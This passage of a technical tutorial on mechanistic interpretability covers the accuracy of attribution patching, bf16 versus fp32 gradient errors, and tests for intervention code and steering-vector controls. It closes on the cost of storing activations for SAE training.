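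In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues counted how many forward passes it took to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, even on two unrelated pieces of text. The softmax fix accounted for most of the further improvement for attention components. GradDrop corrected the estimates for some badly underestimated neurons, but it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

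### Integrated gradients and second-order corrections

The compute needed for integrated gradients depends on what you interpolate. Integrated-gradient edge attribution (EAP-IG) interpolates the whole input from corrupted to clean, so ten steps take ten backward passes and cover every edge. Because the whole input changes, the gradients come from runs unlike those in which only one edge is patched. Researchers usually judge EAP-IG by whether the circuit it selects reproduces the model's behaviour, so a good score doesn't mean that each edge's estimate is accurate.

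Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, moved one attention head at a time instead. They compared this with a correction that adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the starting activation. The code never builds it, because differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives $H\delta$ directly. The multi-step version splits the path into $K$ pieces and corrects each one. In the sigmoid example, a single correction gives only 0.21, while four pieces give 1.04.

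These are the average errors on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with John and Mary, and the other is completing facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
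| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The remaining 40% on Gemma is odd because both path methods should converge on the exact effect with enough steps, but here they agree closely with each other and not with exact patching. That suggests a cause other than curvature, perhaps rounding or a difference between the interventions used in the estimates and in the exact runs.

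Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

For the sigmoid, $\tilde R$ is about 6. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were more than 50% wrong, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

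Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the single correction and ten for integrated gradients. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head and has no approximation error. When a score looks suspicious, patching the head therefore usually takes less compute than correcting its estimate.

### Relevance propagation changes the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the cost of attribution patching but replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In code, this mostly means treating parts of the computation as constants:

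```python
n = (x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)) / std.detach()      # normalisation
y = x * Phi(x).detach()                                # GELU activation
p = 0.5 * (gate * up) + 0.5 * (gate * up).detach()     # gated MLP
```

The rules don't change the forward values. They are meant to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Without the first rule, the gradient through the normalisation's divisor can cancel most of the relevance. The second stops the activation function from distorting the total. The third prevents the input from being counted twice, which would happen with an ordinary gradient because both factors of the product depend on the input.

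Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs of the name task. The table gives the correlation for attribution patching first and for RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
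| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP is a large improvement for MLP outputs and the residual stream. But both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, so these results give little assurance that they work on bigger models. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true values would still score 1. On a second task, in which a 70-million-parameter model chooses between singular and plural verbs, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. RelP also requires choosing rules for each architecture, which adds work and can introduce bugs.

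### Why attribution graphs freeze attention and normalisation

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. It replaces each MLP with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input. Even then, a feature's influence on a later one passes through attention and normalisation, which are nonlinear. The usual solution is to detach the attention patterns and the normalisation's divisors, fixing them at their values for this prompt. Everything between two features is then linear, and the input to feature $t$, before its activation function, is an exact sum:

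$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, and the backward pass gives the weight $w_{s\to t}$. In the frozen model, the attributions have no saturation error, and the edges into a feature are additive.

The drawback is that the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. If a feature on the second "Mary" makes a head look at "John", the graph shows information flowing from "John" to the last position but assigns no attribution to the feature that directed the head there. Changing a feature in the real model also changes attention patterns and divisors, so the result can differ from the graph's prediction. Attribution patching code that accidentally freezes attention has a similar problem, because queries and keys then get no gradient.

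Transcoders don't reproduce MLP outputs exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes for the part they miss. The weights apply to only one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in GPT-2 small. Most of the leading features promoted later years, as expected, but the one ranked 14th of 137 promoted small numbers. Another feature affected the output only when the input year was 11, although in ordinary text it was active before many numbers under 30.

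### When bf16 and fp32 gradients point in different directions

The errors described so far come from the linear approximation, but the gradient itself can also be wrong. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, found a case where the bf16 gradient was almost unrelated to the fp32 one. Lee was fine-tuning Google's Gemma-4 to locate liver lesions in CT scans, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

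Lee computed the first training step's gradient in both formats and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The similarity was at least 0.96 in the upper third of the model. In the lowest layers, it depended on the model and the prompt length.

| Model | Prompt | Cosine similarity in the lowest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, 200–350 tokens | Median about 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 730 tokens | Median 0.48 |
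| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 2,260 tokens | −0.47 to 0.36, median −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | CT images, 2,400–3,600 tokens | Median about 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | CT images | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Natural photos | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | CT images | 0.08 to 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CT images | 0.67 to 0.93 |

Attribution patching is affected because it directly uses the gradients at the hidden states, and these diverge too. On image prompts, their median similarity was 0.96 at layer 21 of 48, 0.6 at layer 19 and 0.2 at layer 17. A bf16 heat map for such a prompt could be sound in its upper half and close to meaningless below. Running it again wouldn't reveal the problem, because repeated bf16 gradients agreed almost perfectly.

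The error comes from the forward pass. When Lee ran the backward pass in fp32 on activations from a bf16 forward pass, the result matched the bf16 gradient. Converting only the backward pass to fp32 therefore doesn't reduce the error here.

To test how much error the gradient tolerates, Lee multiplied every activation in the fp32 run by $1 + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is unit-scale random noise. On five image prompts, noise of $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ changed nothing, so fp32, with rounding errors around $10^{-7}$, is a valid reference. At $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, only 3 of 10 gradients had a similarity above 0.9 to their noise-free versions. The activations in bf16 differ from those in fp32 by 0.3–1.3%, or 30 to 130 times the $10^{-4}$ noise level.

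Lee then traced the sensitivity on image prompts to the MLPs of layers 19–21 at image tokens. Using bf16 activations in those three layers alone reproduced the collapse. On the prompt with the largest gradient, one token accounted for 54% of the gradient's squared length at layer 11. That token was a dark patch near the image border, not the lesion. Yet these MLPs contribute little to the output, since setting their outputs at image tokens to zero raised the loss only from 0.653 to 0.697.

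Higher precision only partly solves the problem, because even the accurate fp32 gradient describes the loss only over a very short distance. When Lee moved the weights a small step along this gradient, the loss fell by 0.33 to 1.18 times the predicted amount. With a step ten times as long, the ratio was 0.18 or less on three of five prompts, and on one of them the loss rose. Attribution patching extrapolates across the entire difference between two activations, so even a correct gradient could give a bad estimate.

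Lee's fix is to detach the outputs of those MLPs at image tokens, which leaves every forward value unchanged:

```python
out = mlp(x)
out = torch.where(is_image[..., None], out.detach(), out)
```

The gradient then kept a similarity of at least 0.97 under noise of $10^{-4}$. Over four training runs, detaching lowered the average validation loss from 0.336 to 0.296, and every detached run beat every ordinary one. The benefit disappeared when Lee froze the lower layers. From the same starting point, an ordinary run reached a loss of 0.332 in fp32 and 0.364 in bf16, while a detached run reached 0.298. The fp32 run used twice the memory and still had gradient spikes.

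Detaching the MLPs doesn't fix the gradients for interpretability, though. The detached gradient's similarity to the true fp32 gradient was only 0.01–0.35, and Lee claims that it trains better, not that it is more accurate. Attribution scores computed this way would ignore every effect that passes through the detached MLPs. With detaching, agreement between bf16 and fp32 rose only to a median of 0.43. The training evidence covers one task and one model, and Lee didn't find the cause of the disagreement on long text prompts, where agreement declines more gradually with depth.

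### Bergson's test for per-example gradients

Some methods need a separate gradient for each example, for instance to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Bergson is a library that collects such gradients. Its documentation, Bergson's *Numerical Stability*, warns that in some models an example's gradient depends on the batch it is in, and blames the fast attention kernels. One command checks a model:

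```
bergson test_model_configuration --model <model_name>
```

It compares gradients with and without padding and in batches of equal length. It then tries increasingly strict settings and reports which ones the model needs. It also checks for duplicated start and end markers. The slower settings use PyTorch's plain "math" attention, fp32, or both. The compromise is fp32 with TF32 matrix products. These are the times, in seconds, for 500 documents on one A100 GPU.

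| Setting | Pythia-160M | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| bf16, math attention | 31.0 | 53.9 |
| fp32 with TF32 | 26.6 | 51.3 |
| fp32 with TF32, math attention | 27.5 | 54.0 |
| fp32 | 35.4 | 131.8 |
| fp32, math attention | 40.6 | 141.2 |

For the larger model, full fp32 with math attention triples the time, while the TF32 version adds only 19%. The test checks whether gradients are consistent, not whether they are accurate. TF32 rounds its inputs by up to about 0.0005, which is more than the noise that disrupted most of Lee's gradients, so it probably wouldn't be precise enough for Gemma-4 on long image prompts.

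### Fitting the backward pass into memory

A backward pass needs activations from every layer, so it uses far more memory than a forward pass. Attribution patching never uses weight gradients, so the easiest way to save memory is to turn them off. This saves 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model in bf16. The code then has to call `requires_grad_()` on the embedding output, or PyTorch won't record a graph.

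Gradient checkpointing stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which takes roughly one extra forward pass. The recomputation can call hooks a second time. A hook that counts positions then advances its counter twice, and a hook that saves activations may replace its saved tensor with a copy that never receives a gradient. In `transformers`, checkpointing usually works only in training mode, which also turns on dropout in models that have it, so the researcher has to set the dropout modules back to evaluation mode separately.

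Storing the weights in 4 bits shrinks a 31-billion-parameter model from 62 GB in bf16 to about 16 GB. You can still compute gradients with respect to the activations, because the software converts the weights back to a higher-precision format for each multiplication. Lee used 4-bit weights for Gemma-4-31B, which didn't fit on a 96 GB GPU in fp32, and found the same disagreement as in the 12B model at full precision. Quantisation changes the model slightly, so the exact patching runs used for comparison should use the same 4-bit weights.

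### The finite-difference check

A direct way to test a gradient is to take a small step and see whether the metric moves as predicted. For attribution patching, the step is a fraction $t$ of the full patch:

$$r(t) = \frac{M(a_{\text{corr}} + t\,\delta) - M(a_{\text{corr}})}{t\,\hat\Delta}$$

If the code is right, $r(t)$ approaches 1 as $t$ shrinks. In the sigmoid example, it is 1.06 at $t = 0.01$, 1.9 at 0.1 and 33.6 at 1, so the code is correct and the estimate fails because the curve bends. If the ratio settles at 32, the gradient probably came from a metric averaged over a batch of 32, which makes the estimate 32 times too small. If it settles at some other value that varies from site to site, a stray detach is a more likely cause.

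The check needs fp32 or, for a small model, fp64. Even then, the smallest steps can be lost to rounding. At Lee's shortest step, the changes in loss were too small to measure in fp32, so it's best to try several values of $t$ and look for a range where the ratio is stable. A ratio that isn't stable at any step size suggests a gradient like Gemma-4's. Checking one early, one middle and one late layer takes about a dozen forward passes.

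### When to confirm by exact patching

Gradient estimates are unnecessary when you have enough compute to patch every site exactly, as you do for most sweeps over layers and positions on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues expect the linear approximation to be less accurate for large components such as whole layers, and in RelP's tests, attribution patching often performed poorly on the residual stream.

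When testing neurons, SAE latents, or heads over many prompts, researchers should use gradient estimates to choose what to patch first. They should then confirm every component they name in a paper, and measure every effect size they report, with an exact patching run. Patching from the highest estimate down exposes false positives. How far down to go depends heavily on the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B, which has up to 14,336 neurons per layer. They needed 32 exact measurements per layer to reduce the average error to 1% on verb agreement, 2,416 on the name task, and 5,664 on factual completion. If the aim is only to find the ten most important neurons, checking the largest estimates is nearly always enough.

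To test a claim that the other components don't matter, the researcher should patch a random sample from across the whole ranking, say 32 to 64 components, because working down the list never reaches a component whose effect the gradient missed. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors on one prompt often share a sign, so adding the sample's median error to the estimates for unmeasured components improves them. With 256 measurements per layer, this lowered the average error on Gemma by 17–26% compared with using the same time to measure the components with the largest estimates. The median has to come from the random sample, since taking it from the top-ranked components made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is riskier, since it cut the error of average effects by 75–79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% for one model on the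 name task.

Kramár and colleagues put an upper bound on the effect of any component the ranking missed. They patch random groups of the remaining components together and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. The bound holds if effects are roughly additive.

If bf16 and fp32 gradients disagree at the layer of interest, the whole ranking is suspect, so verifying its top entries isn't enough. You can either use an fp32 gradient that passes the finite-difference check or use exact patching on larger groups, such as whole layers or heads. Unstable gradients can't affect exact patching because it uses no backward pass.

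## How do you check that the code performs the intervention you meant?

Researchers use exact patching to check gradient estimates, so a mistake in the patching code can make both unreliable. You can first test the code on a few interventions whose results you can predict with certainty, which takes minutes. The experiment's own result can't serve as a test, because it is what you're trying to find out. Indirect signs that a model works are much weaker evidence. *Prove It's Right*, a tutorial from the chip maker Tenstorrent, describes a converted model that passed four independent checks and still computed the wrong function.

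### Interventions with known results

| Test | Predicted result | Bugs it catches | Bugs it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | No change | Reading and writing at different sites, double normalisation, wrongly split heads | A hook that never runs |
| Patch the whole residual stream at one layer with clean values | Clean output | A hook that never runs, skipped prompts or positions | A wrong layer, if the code reads and writes at the same one |
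| Steer with a zero vector | No change | Side effects such as rescaling | A hook that never runs |
| Steer with a huge vector | Very different output | A hook that never runs, an empty slice | Wrong layer, position or sign |
| Edit one position | Earlier positions unchanged | Edits that start too early | Edits that start too late |
| Count the hook's calls | One per layer and pass | Missing or duplicate hooks | A hook that runs but returns nothing |
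| Remove the hooks and rerun | Original output | Leftover hooks, altered weights | Anything already wrong in the first baseline |

The first and third tests are null interventions. They should leave the logits bitwise identical as long as tensor shapes stay the same, because copying a number or adding zero to it doesn't round it. Neither is very useful alone, since code that does nothing passes both. An edit made through a sparse autoencoder can pass only if the code adds back whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

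The full-stream patch is the best single test of patching code. In most models, later layers get information about the prompt's content only from the residual stream, so replacing all of it with the clean run's must give the clean logits and a share of exactly 1. A share of 0 means that the hook didn't run or its edit was lost. A share of about an eighth in a batch of eight suggests that the hook edited only the first prompt. The two prompts need the same length and mask. Even then, some architectures are exceptions, such as Gemma 3n, which also feeds a vector for each token directly into every layer, so a trace of the corrupted prompt remains.

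This prediction doesn't extend to partial patches. In their experiment comparing correct and scrambled examples of a task, Shih and colleagues also patched one layer at only the final position. The patch restored 1.4% of the reference effect in Qwen2.5-7B and −1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier positions still held activations from the scrambled prompt, so failing to reproduce the clean output doesn't necessarily indicate a bug.

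For the reference effect, Shih and colleagues replaced the final position after every remaining block, and the models then preferred the target answer on all 64 prompts. The last replacement supplies the input to the unembedding, so the logits for the first answer token have to match those of the correct prompt. The result is therefore a good test of the code but weak evidence about the model.

One test is to have the hook add a huge vector, say 100 times as long as a typical activation, at every position. Hardly anything else is left after normalisation, so the model should make nearly the same prediction whatever the prompt. A change in the output is not enough, because an overflow in fp16 changes it too, so the test should also check that the logits are finite.

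Counting calls is most useful during generation. Producing 20 tokens with a KV cache should give 20 calls per hooked layer. In TransformerBridge, a count of 0 can mean that a setting is off. Hook points such as `hook_result`, which holds the separate output of each attention head, always exist, so a hook can be attached to them, but according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module*, they receive values only when a matching setting is on.

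### A patch that lands one layer late

Suppose a researcher wants to patch the residual stream entering layer 5 but attaches the hook to the output of `model.transformer.h[5]`, which is the stream entering layer 6. The code collects its clean activations with the same hook, so the values it writes match the location where it writes them.

Every test in the table passes, as long as the full-stream test compares only the logits. But each row of the heat map has the wrong label. In the GPT-2 example from the first section, heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information away from the changed name. The faulty map would show this happening in layers 6 and 7, and the researcher would study the wrong heads.

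To catch this, you need to predict where the change begins. The code below records each block's input with and without the edit, and prints a 1 wherever the two differ.

```python
def block_inputs(ids):
    seen = []
    def record(module, args):
        seen.append(args[0].detach().clone())
    handles = [b.register_forward_pre_hook(record)
               for b in model.transformer.h]
    try:
        model(ids)
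    finally:
        for h in handles:
            h.remove()
    return torch.stack(seen)[:, 0]     # layer, position, width

before = block_inputs(ids)
handle = attach_edit()                 # the hook under test
after = block_inputs(ids)
handle.remove()
print((before != after).any(dim=-1).int())
```

For an edit to position 2 of a six-token prompt, the relevant rows look like this.

| Input to | Intended edit | One layer late |
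|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Layer 5 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Layer 6 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Layer 7 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

The same printout covers the position test and also shows when an edit starts too late. Adding a random vector works best here, because patching in real activations from positions before the first changed word would change nothing. In a mixture-of-experts model, an edit can send a later token to another expert, which changes how many tokens each expert processes at once. Earlier positions may then change by a rounding error, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

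A slightly different version of the bug is easier to catch. In Hugging Face's output, `hidden_states[5]` is the stream entering layer 5. Code that copies clean values from there to the output of `h[5]` reads from the right place but writes one layer late, which erases layer 5's own contribution.

| Test | Reads and writes one layer late | Only writes one layer late |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with own activations | Passes | Fails |
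| Patch the whole stream, compare logits | Passes | Fails |
| Zero vector, huge vector, hook count, return to baseline | Pass | Pass |
| First changed layer | Fails | Fails |

### Bugs that carry over from one run to the next

Some bugs depend on what ran earlier. A common one in notebooks comes from running the same cell twice. The second run attaches another hook and overwrites the variable `handle`, so the steering vector is now added twice, and `handle.remove()` removes only the newer hook. Attaching hooks inside a `try` block and removing them in `finally`, as in the code above, prevents this and also deals with runs that stop halfway. To find hooks that are already stuck, you can count them:

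```python
sum(len(m._forward_hooks) + len(m._forward_pre_hooks)
    for m in model.modules())
```

The number should match the one from just after loading, which may not be zero, because some libraries attach hooks of their own.

Saved activations can also change after the code has saved them. Slicing a tensor in PyTorch usually gives a view, which shares its memory with the original:

```python
saved = h[:, 7]            # view
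h[:, 7] += v               # saved now contains v too
```

If the researcher then subtracts `saved` to measure how far the edit moved the activation, the result is 0, because the edit changed `saved` too. Calling `.clone()` makes a real copy, but `.detach()` doesn't. The easiest calls to get wrong are those that copy only when a conversion is needed. `.cpu()` copies a tensor from the GPU but returns the same tensor if it's already on the CPU, and `.float()` copies a bf16 tensor but not an fp32 one. A script can therefore work in bf16 on a GPU but fail in fp32 on a laptop's CPU.

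The same mistake can happen with a cache of clean activations, and it caused the errors in Rana's first results. If a patch edits the cached tensor in place, the next patch starts from the altered values. Rerunning part of the sweep in a different order is a good way to detect this. The result for layer 5, position 7 shouldn't depend on which sites were patched before it, so any difference larger than rounding error means state has leaked between patches.

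Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Hugging Face's `from_pretrained` turns it off, but a training loop turns it back on, and it stays on until the code calls `model.eval()`. GPT-2 drops 10% of values at several points, while Llama models normally use no dropout, so a script that omits this call can be right for Llama but wrong for GPT-2. TransformerLens also warns of stray dropout layers inside wrapper code. Running the same prompt twice reveals the noise, which averaging over many prompts hides.

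### What nnterp tests when it loads a model

Some libraries run these tests themselves. Each time nnterp loads a model, it checks that modules return tensors of the expected shape, that attention probabilities sum to 1, that interventions affect the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. The attention test also changes the probabilities and confirms that the output changes. This guards against the earlier problem, where the code edits a copy of the attention pattern that the model has already used.

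Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may get through. For instance, a model might transform the attention probabilities again after the hook point. The values at the hook point would still sum to 1, and editing them would still change the output, but they wouldn't be the weights the model finally applies. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* recommends printing the source code around the hook point to rule this out. The attention tests run only when the researcher has enabled attention probabilities, and loading with `allow_dispatch=False` skips some of the other tests.

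The same documentation suggests that an architecture nobody has officially tested is probably working correctly if it loads. That's reasonable for nnterp's own names and shapes, but the load-time tests don't check the researcher's code. They would all pass even if a patch were applied one layer too late.

### TransformerBridge's verification phases

TransformerLens has a more thorough suite, which its developers run before they mark a model as verified. Its *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* lists what each phase of the suite compares, and its *Contributing* gives the scores needed to pass.

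| Phase | What it tests | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward pass against the Hugging Face model | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks and gradients with raw weights, against HookedTransformer | 75%, with matching logits and loss |
| 3 | The same comparison with processed weights | 75%, with matching logits and loss |
| 4 | Quality of generated text, scored by a GPT-2 model | None; below 50% adds a note |

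Further phases cover models that process images or audio. Phase 2 matters most for interventions because it includes a test that ablates an activation and compares the effect with that of the same ablation in HookedTransformer. This phase usually fails because a hook is missing or an in-place operation has replaced the tensor the hook receives.

A model labeled "verified" can still have faulty hooks. A score of 75% allows some tests to fail, and the documented default for the test that compares activations at all hook points lets half of them mismatch. A separate test of the most commonly used hooks has a much stricter default of 0.02. The contributing guide advises reading the score for each phase as well as the final status. It also warns that a wrong start-marker setting or a missing weight adjustment can lower the phase 4 score without failing the model.

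HookedTransformer is also a weaker reference than it used to be. Its acceptance tests are currently switched off because of a problem in the automated test system, so changes to it get almost no acceptance testing.

Coverage varies between models. By default, the verifier picks the ten most downloaded unverified models of each architecture, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*. Architectures that aren't transformers can skip individual phases or the whole suite, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026). The equivalence tests in phases 2 and 3 convert bf16 models to fp32 first. This is the right way to look for bugs, but a pass doesn't measure the noise in a bf16 experiment.

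For a model that matters to a paper, it's safest to run the verifier yourself on the exact checkpoint and version. You still need the tests from the first table afterwards, because the suite can't check hooks you wrote.

### Models whose circuits are known

Each test so far covers one part of the code. To test a whole pipeline, from collecting activations to naming the responsible components, you need a model whose mechanism you already know.

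Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, produces such models by translating a short program into transformer weights, so the researcher knows what every component does. For example, in a program that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head in a later layer averages the marks. If the ablation code is correct, ablating that head destroys the answer, and ablating a head that the program never uses changes nothing. In a Tracr model, the one-layer-late patch would produce a heat map shifted by one layer relative to the program.

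Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones because most components do nothing and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. A method can therefore succeed on Tracr models and fail on real ones, although a failure on Tracr is good evidence of a bug. InterpBench narrows the gap with small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow a known circuit. The training swaps activations between runs and penalises the model when the output doesn't change as it should under that circuit.

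Large pretrained models have no known correct circuit to check against, so benchmarks such as *MIB* measure how well a method finds the components that matter most for a task, using the same models and fixed pairs of inputs for every method. This helps to compare methods, but a low score could come from either a bug or a weak method, so small models with known circuits are better for debugging.

### Does a correct intervention support the conclusion?

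Code that does what the researcher intended can still support a false conclusion. Suppose adding an "honesty" vector at layer 15 makes a model's answers more honest. Any vector of the same length might have had the same effect, as might the honesty vector at any other layer, or a vector built from arbitrary labels. Each of these possibilities needs a separate control.

The control for length is another direction $r$, scaled to the length of the steering vector $v$:

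$$r' = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\, r$$

Shih and colleagues ran several such controls for two vectors, one that makes Qwen put verbs into the past tense and one that makes Llama translate into Spanish. The effects are expressed as fractions of the reference effect described above.

| Direction, all at the same length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
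| Steering vector for another task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Average difference between correct and scrambled prompts | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The other controls show that Qwen's vector isn't specific to its task, since a vector for a different task works at least as well. With only the random control, it would have looked specific. Random directions are a weak control because they mostly miss the directions the model uses, so a claim of specificity needs at least one control built from real activations. The study also used only one random direction per model. A single draw can have a large effect, as Llama's −0.32 shows, so it would be better to draw twenty and report the spread.

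Rounding in bf16 limits how closely the lengths of two vectors can match. For a supplementary test, Shih and colleagues built control vectors nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, with the same length and the same first-order effect on the answer. They had decided beforehand to allow a difference in length of at most 0.001%, but after conversion to bf16 the differences reached 0.0098% in Qwen and 0.0124% in Llama. The results favoured their argument, with effects of 0.10 and −0.14 for the controls compared with 0.54 and 0.82 for the steering vectors. They still reported the test as inconclusive and left it out of their main argument.

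A mismatch of 0.01% almost certainly can't explain differences that large. The researchers were still right to keep to the rule, because a tolerance is no safeguard if people loosen it after seeing the results. But they set it too low. If a vector's 3,584 entries are roughly normally distributed, bf16 rounding typically changes its length by about 0.005%, so there was almost no chance that all 128 prompts would stay within 0.001%. They could have avoided this by measuring the noise floor before setting the tolerance.

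A wrong-layer control repeats the edit at a different layer. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results because each block changes the residual stream only a little, so a claim about one particular layer requires measuring the effect at every layer. Shih and colleagues also added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. For all fourteen vectors they tested this way, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network. The vector therefore had to stay in the residual stream for many layers to have its effect, which makes it unlikely that the model quickly turned it into another lasting representation of the task.

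To test whether the labels matter, you can shuffle them among the prompts, recompute the vector and rescale it to the original length. If the labels didn't matter, the real vector would have a larger effect than all of 19 shuffled ones only 1 time in 20. For a probe, accuracy on held-out texts should fall to chance after shuffling. If it doesn't, the same texts may appear in both the training and the test data. But shuffling can't reveal a confound. If the honest examples are all longer than the dishonest ones, the real vector may encode length and still have a larger effect than every shuffled vector.

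A dose-response curve shows how the effect changes with the strength $\alpha$. The effect should be zero at $\alpha = 0$, and for small strengths it should usually change sign when $\alpha$ does. The curve also helps distinguish a proportional response from one that appears only above a threshold. Shrinking Qwen's steering vector by a factor of about 77, to the size of a natural change, reduced its effect from 0.544 to 0.007. A proportional response would produce the same drop, since 0.544 / 77 is about 0.007, but two points can't rule out a threshold. It's worth measuring five or six strengths and recording fluency at each one.

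Even with all these controls, the strength of the conclusion depends on what the experiment varied. In the puzzle task described earlier, Shih and colleagues edited only a small subspace that encodes the puzzle's state, which produced the intended next state in 80% of cases. A steering vector built by a standard method did so in 64% of cases. At most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in that subspace, a difference between the two interventions that the outputs alone might not reveal.

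A further test provided the evidence that the subspace edit changed the state. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match the new move. An edit that only pushed the model towards one answer wouldn't produce this pattern. A paper needs this test if it makes a claim about what the edited activation represents, but not if it claims only that the edit controls the output.

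### A checklist in order

1. Run one prompt twice with no hooks attached and confirm that the logits are identical.
2. Patch the run with its own activations, or steer with a zero vector, and confirm that nothing changes.
3. Patch the whole residual stream at one layer and compare the result with the clean logits.
4. Add a random vector at one position and print which layers and positions change.
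5. Count the hook's calls during generation, and compare each prompt alone with the same prompt in its batch. If the experiment uses gradients, add the finite-difference check.
6. Remove the hooks, confirm that the baseline returns, and repeat a few sites in a different order.
7. Run the whole pipeline on a small model with a known circuit.
8. Choose the controls and tolerances, then run the experiment.

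The first six steps need only a few prompts, so you can run them as an automatic test whenever the code, the model or a library version changes.

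## Should activations be stored on disk or recomputed as they are needed?

Once the hooks work, a researcher can collect activations in bulk, most often to train an SAE. The researcher can save them to disk first or have the model produce them while the SAE trains. Saving them is usually worthwhile if there will be more than one training run and the disks are big and fast enough.

### How much space activations take

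The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries per token. In bf16 each entry takes two bytes, so one layer's activations take 4,608 bytes per token, or 4.6 TB for a billion tokens. All 26 layers take 120 TB. Storing the text itself as token IDs takes four bytes per token, less than a thousandth of the space of one layer's activations.

*Gemma Scope* used fp32, which doubles these figures. Eight billion tokens at one site of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 TiB (a TiB is 1.1 TB), and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much. The successor is broader, with SAEs at three sites in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, as well as transcoders and dictionaries that span several layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025).

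### How many training runs make storage worthwhile?

Let $G$ be the cost of running the model over the dataset once, $W$ the cost of writing and shuffling the activations, $S$ the cost of keeping them on disk for the length of the project, and $R$ the cost of reading them for one training run. For $n$ runs, recomputing costs $nG$ and storing costs $G + W + S + nR$. Storing is cheaper when

$$n > \frac{G + W + S}{G - R}$$

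as long as reading costs less than recomputing. *Gemma Scope* reports that keeping activations for 10–100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once, so $S \le 0.1G$. If $W$ and $R$ are each $0.05G$ (an invented figure), the threshold is 1.2 and storage pays from the second run. With expensive storage, say $S = 2G$ and $W = R = 0.1G$, it pays from the fourth.

The formula assumes that each run needs its own forward passes. If you know all the settings in advance, you can train every SAE from a single pass, and the total for recomputing is only $G$. Gemma Scope stored activations despite the expense so that SAEs could be retrained at will. Stopping the forward pass after the last layer you need can also halve $G$ for a middle layer.

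### Storing fewer activations and replaying them

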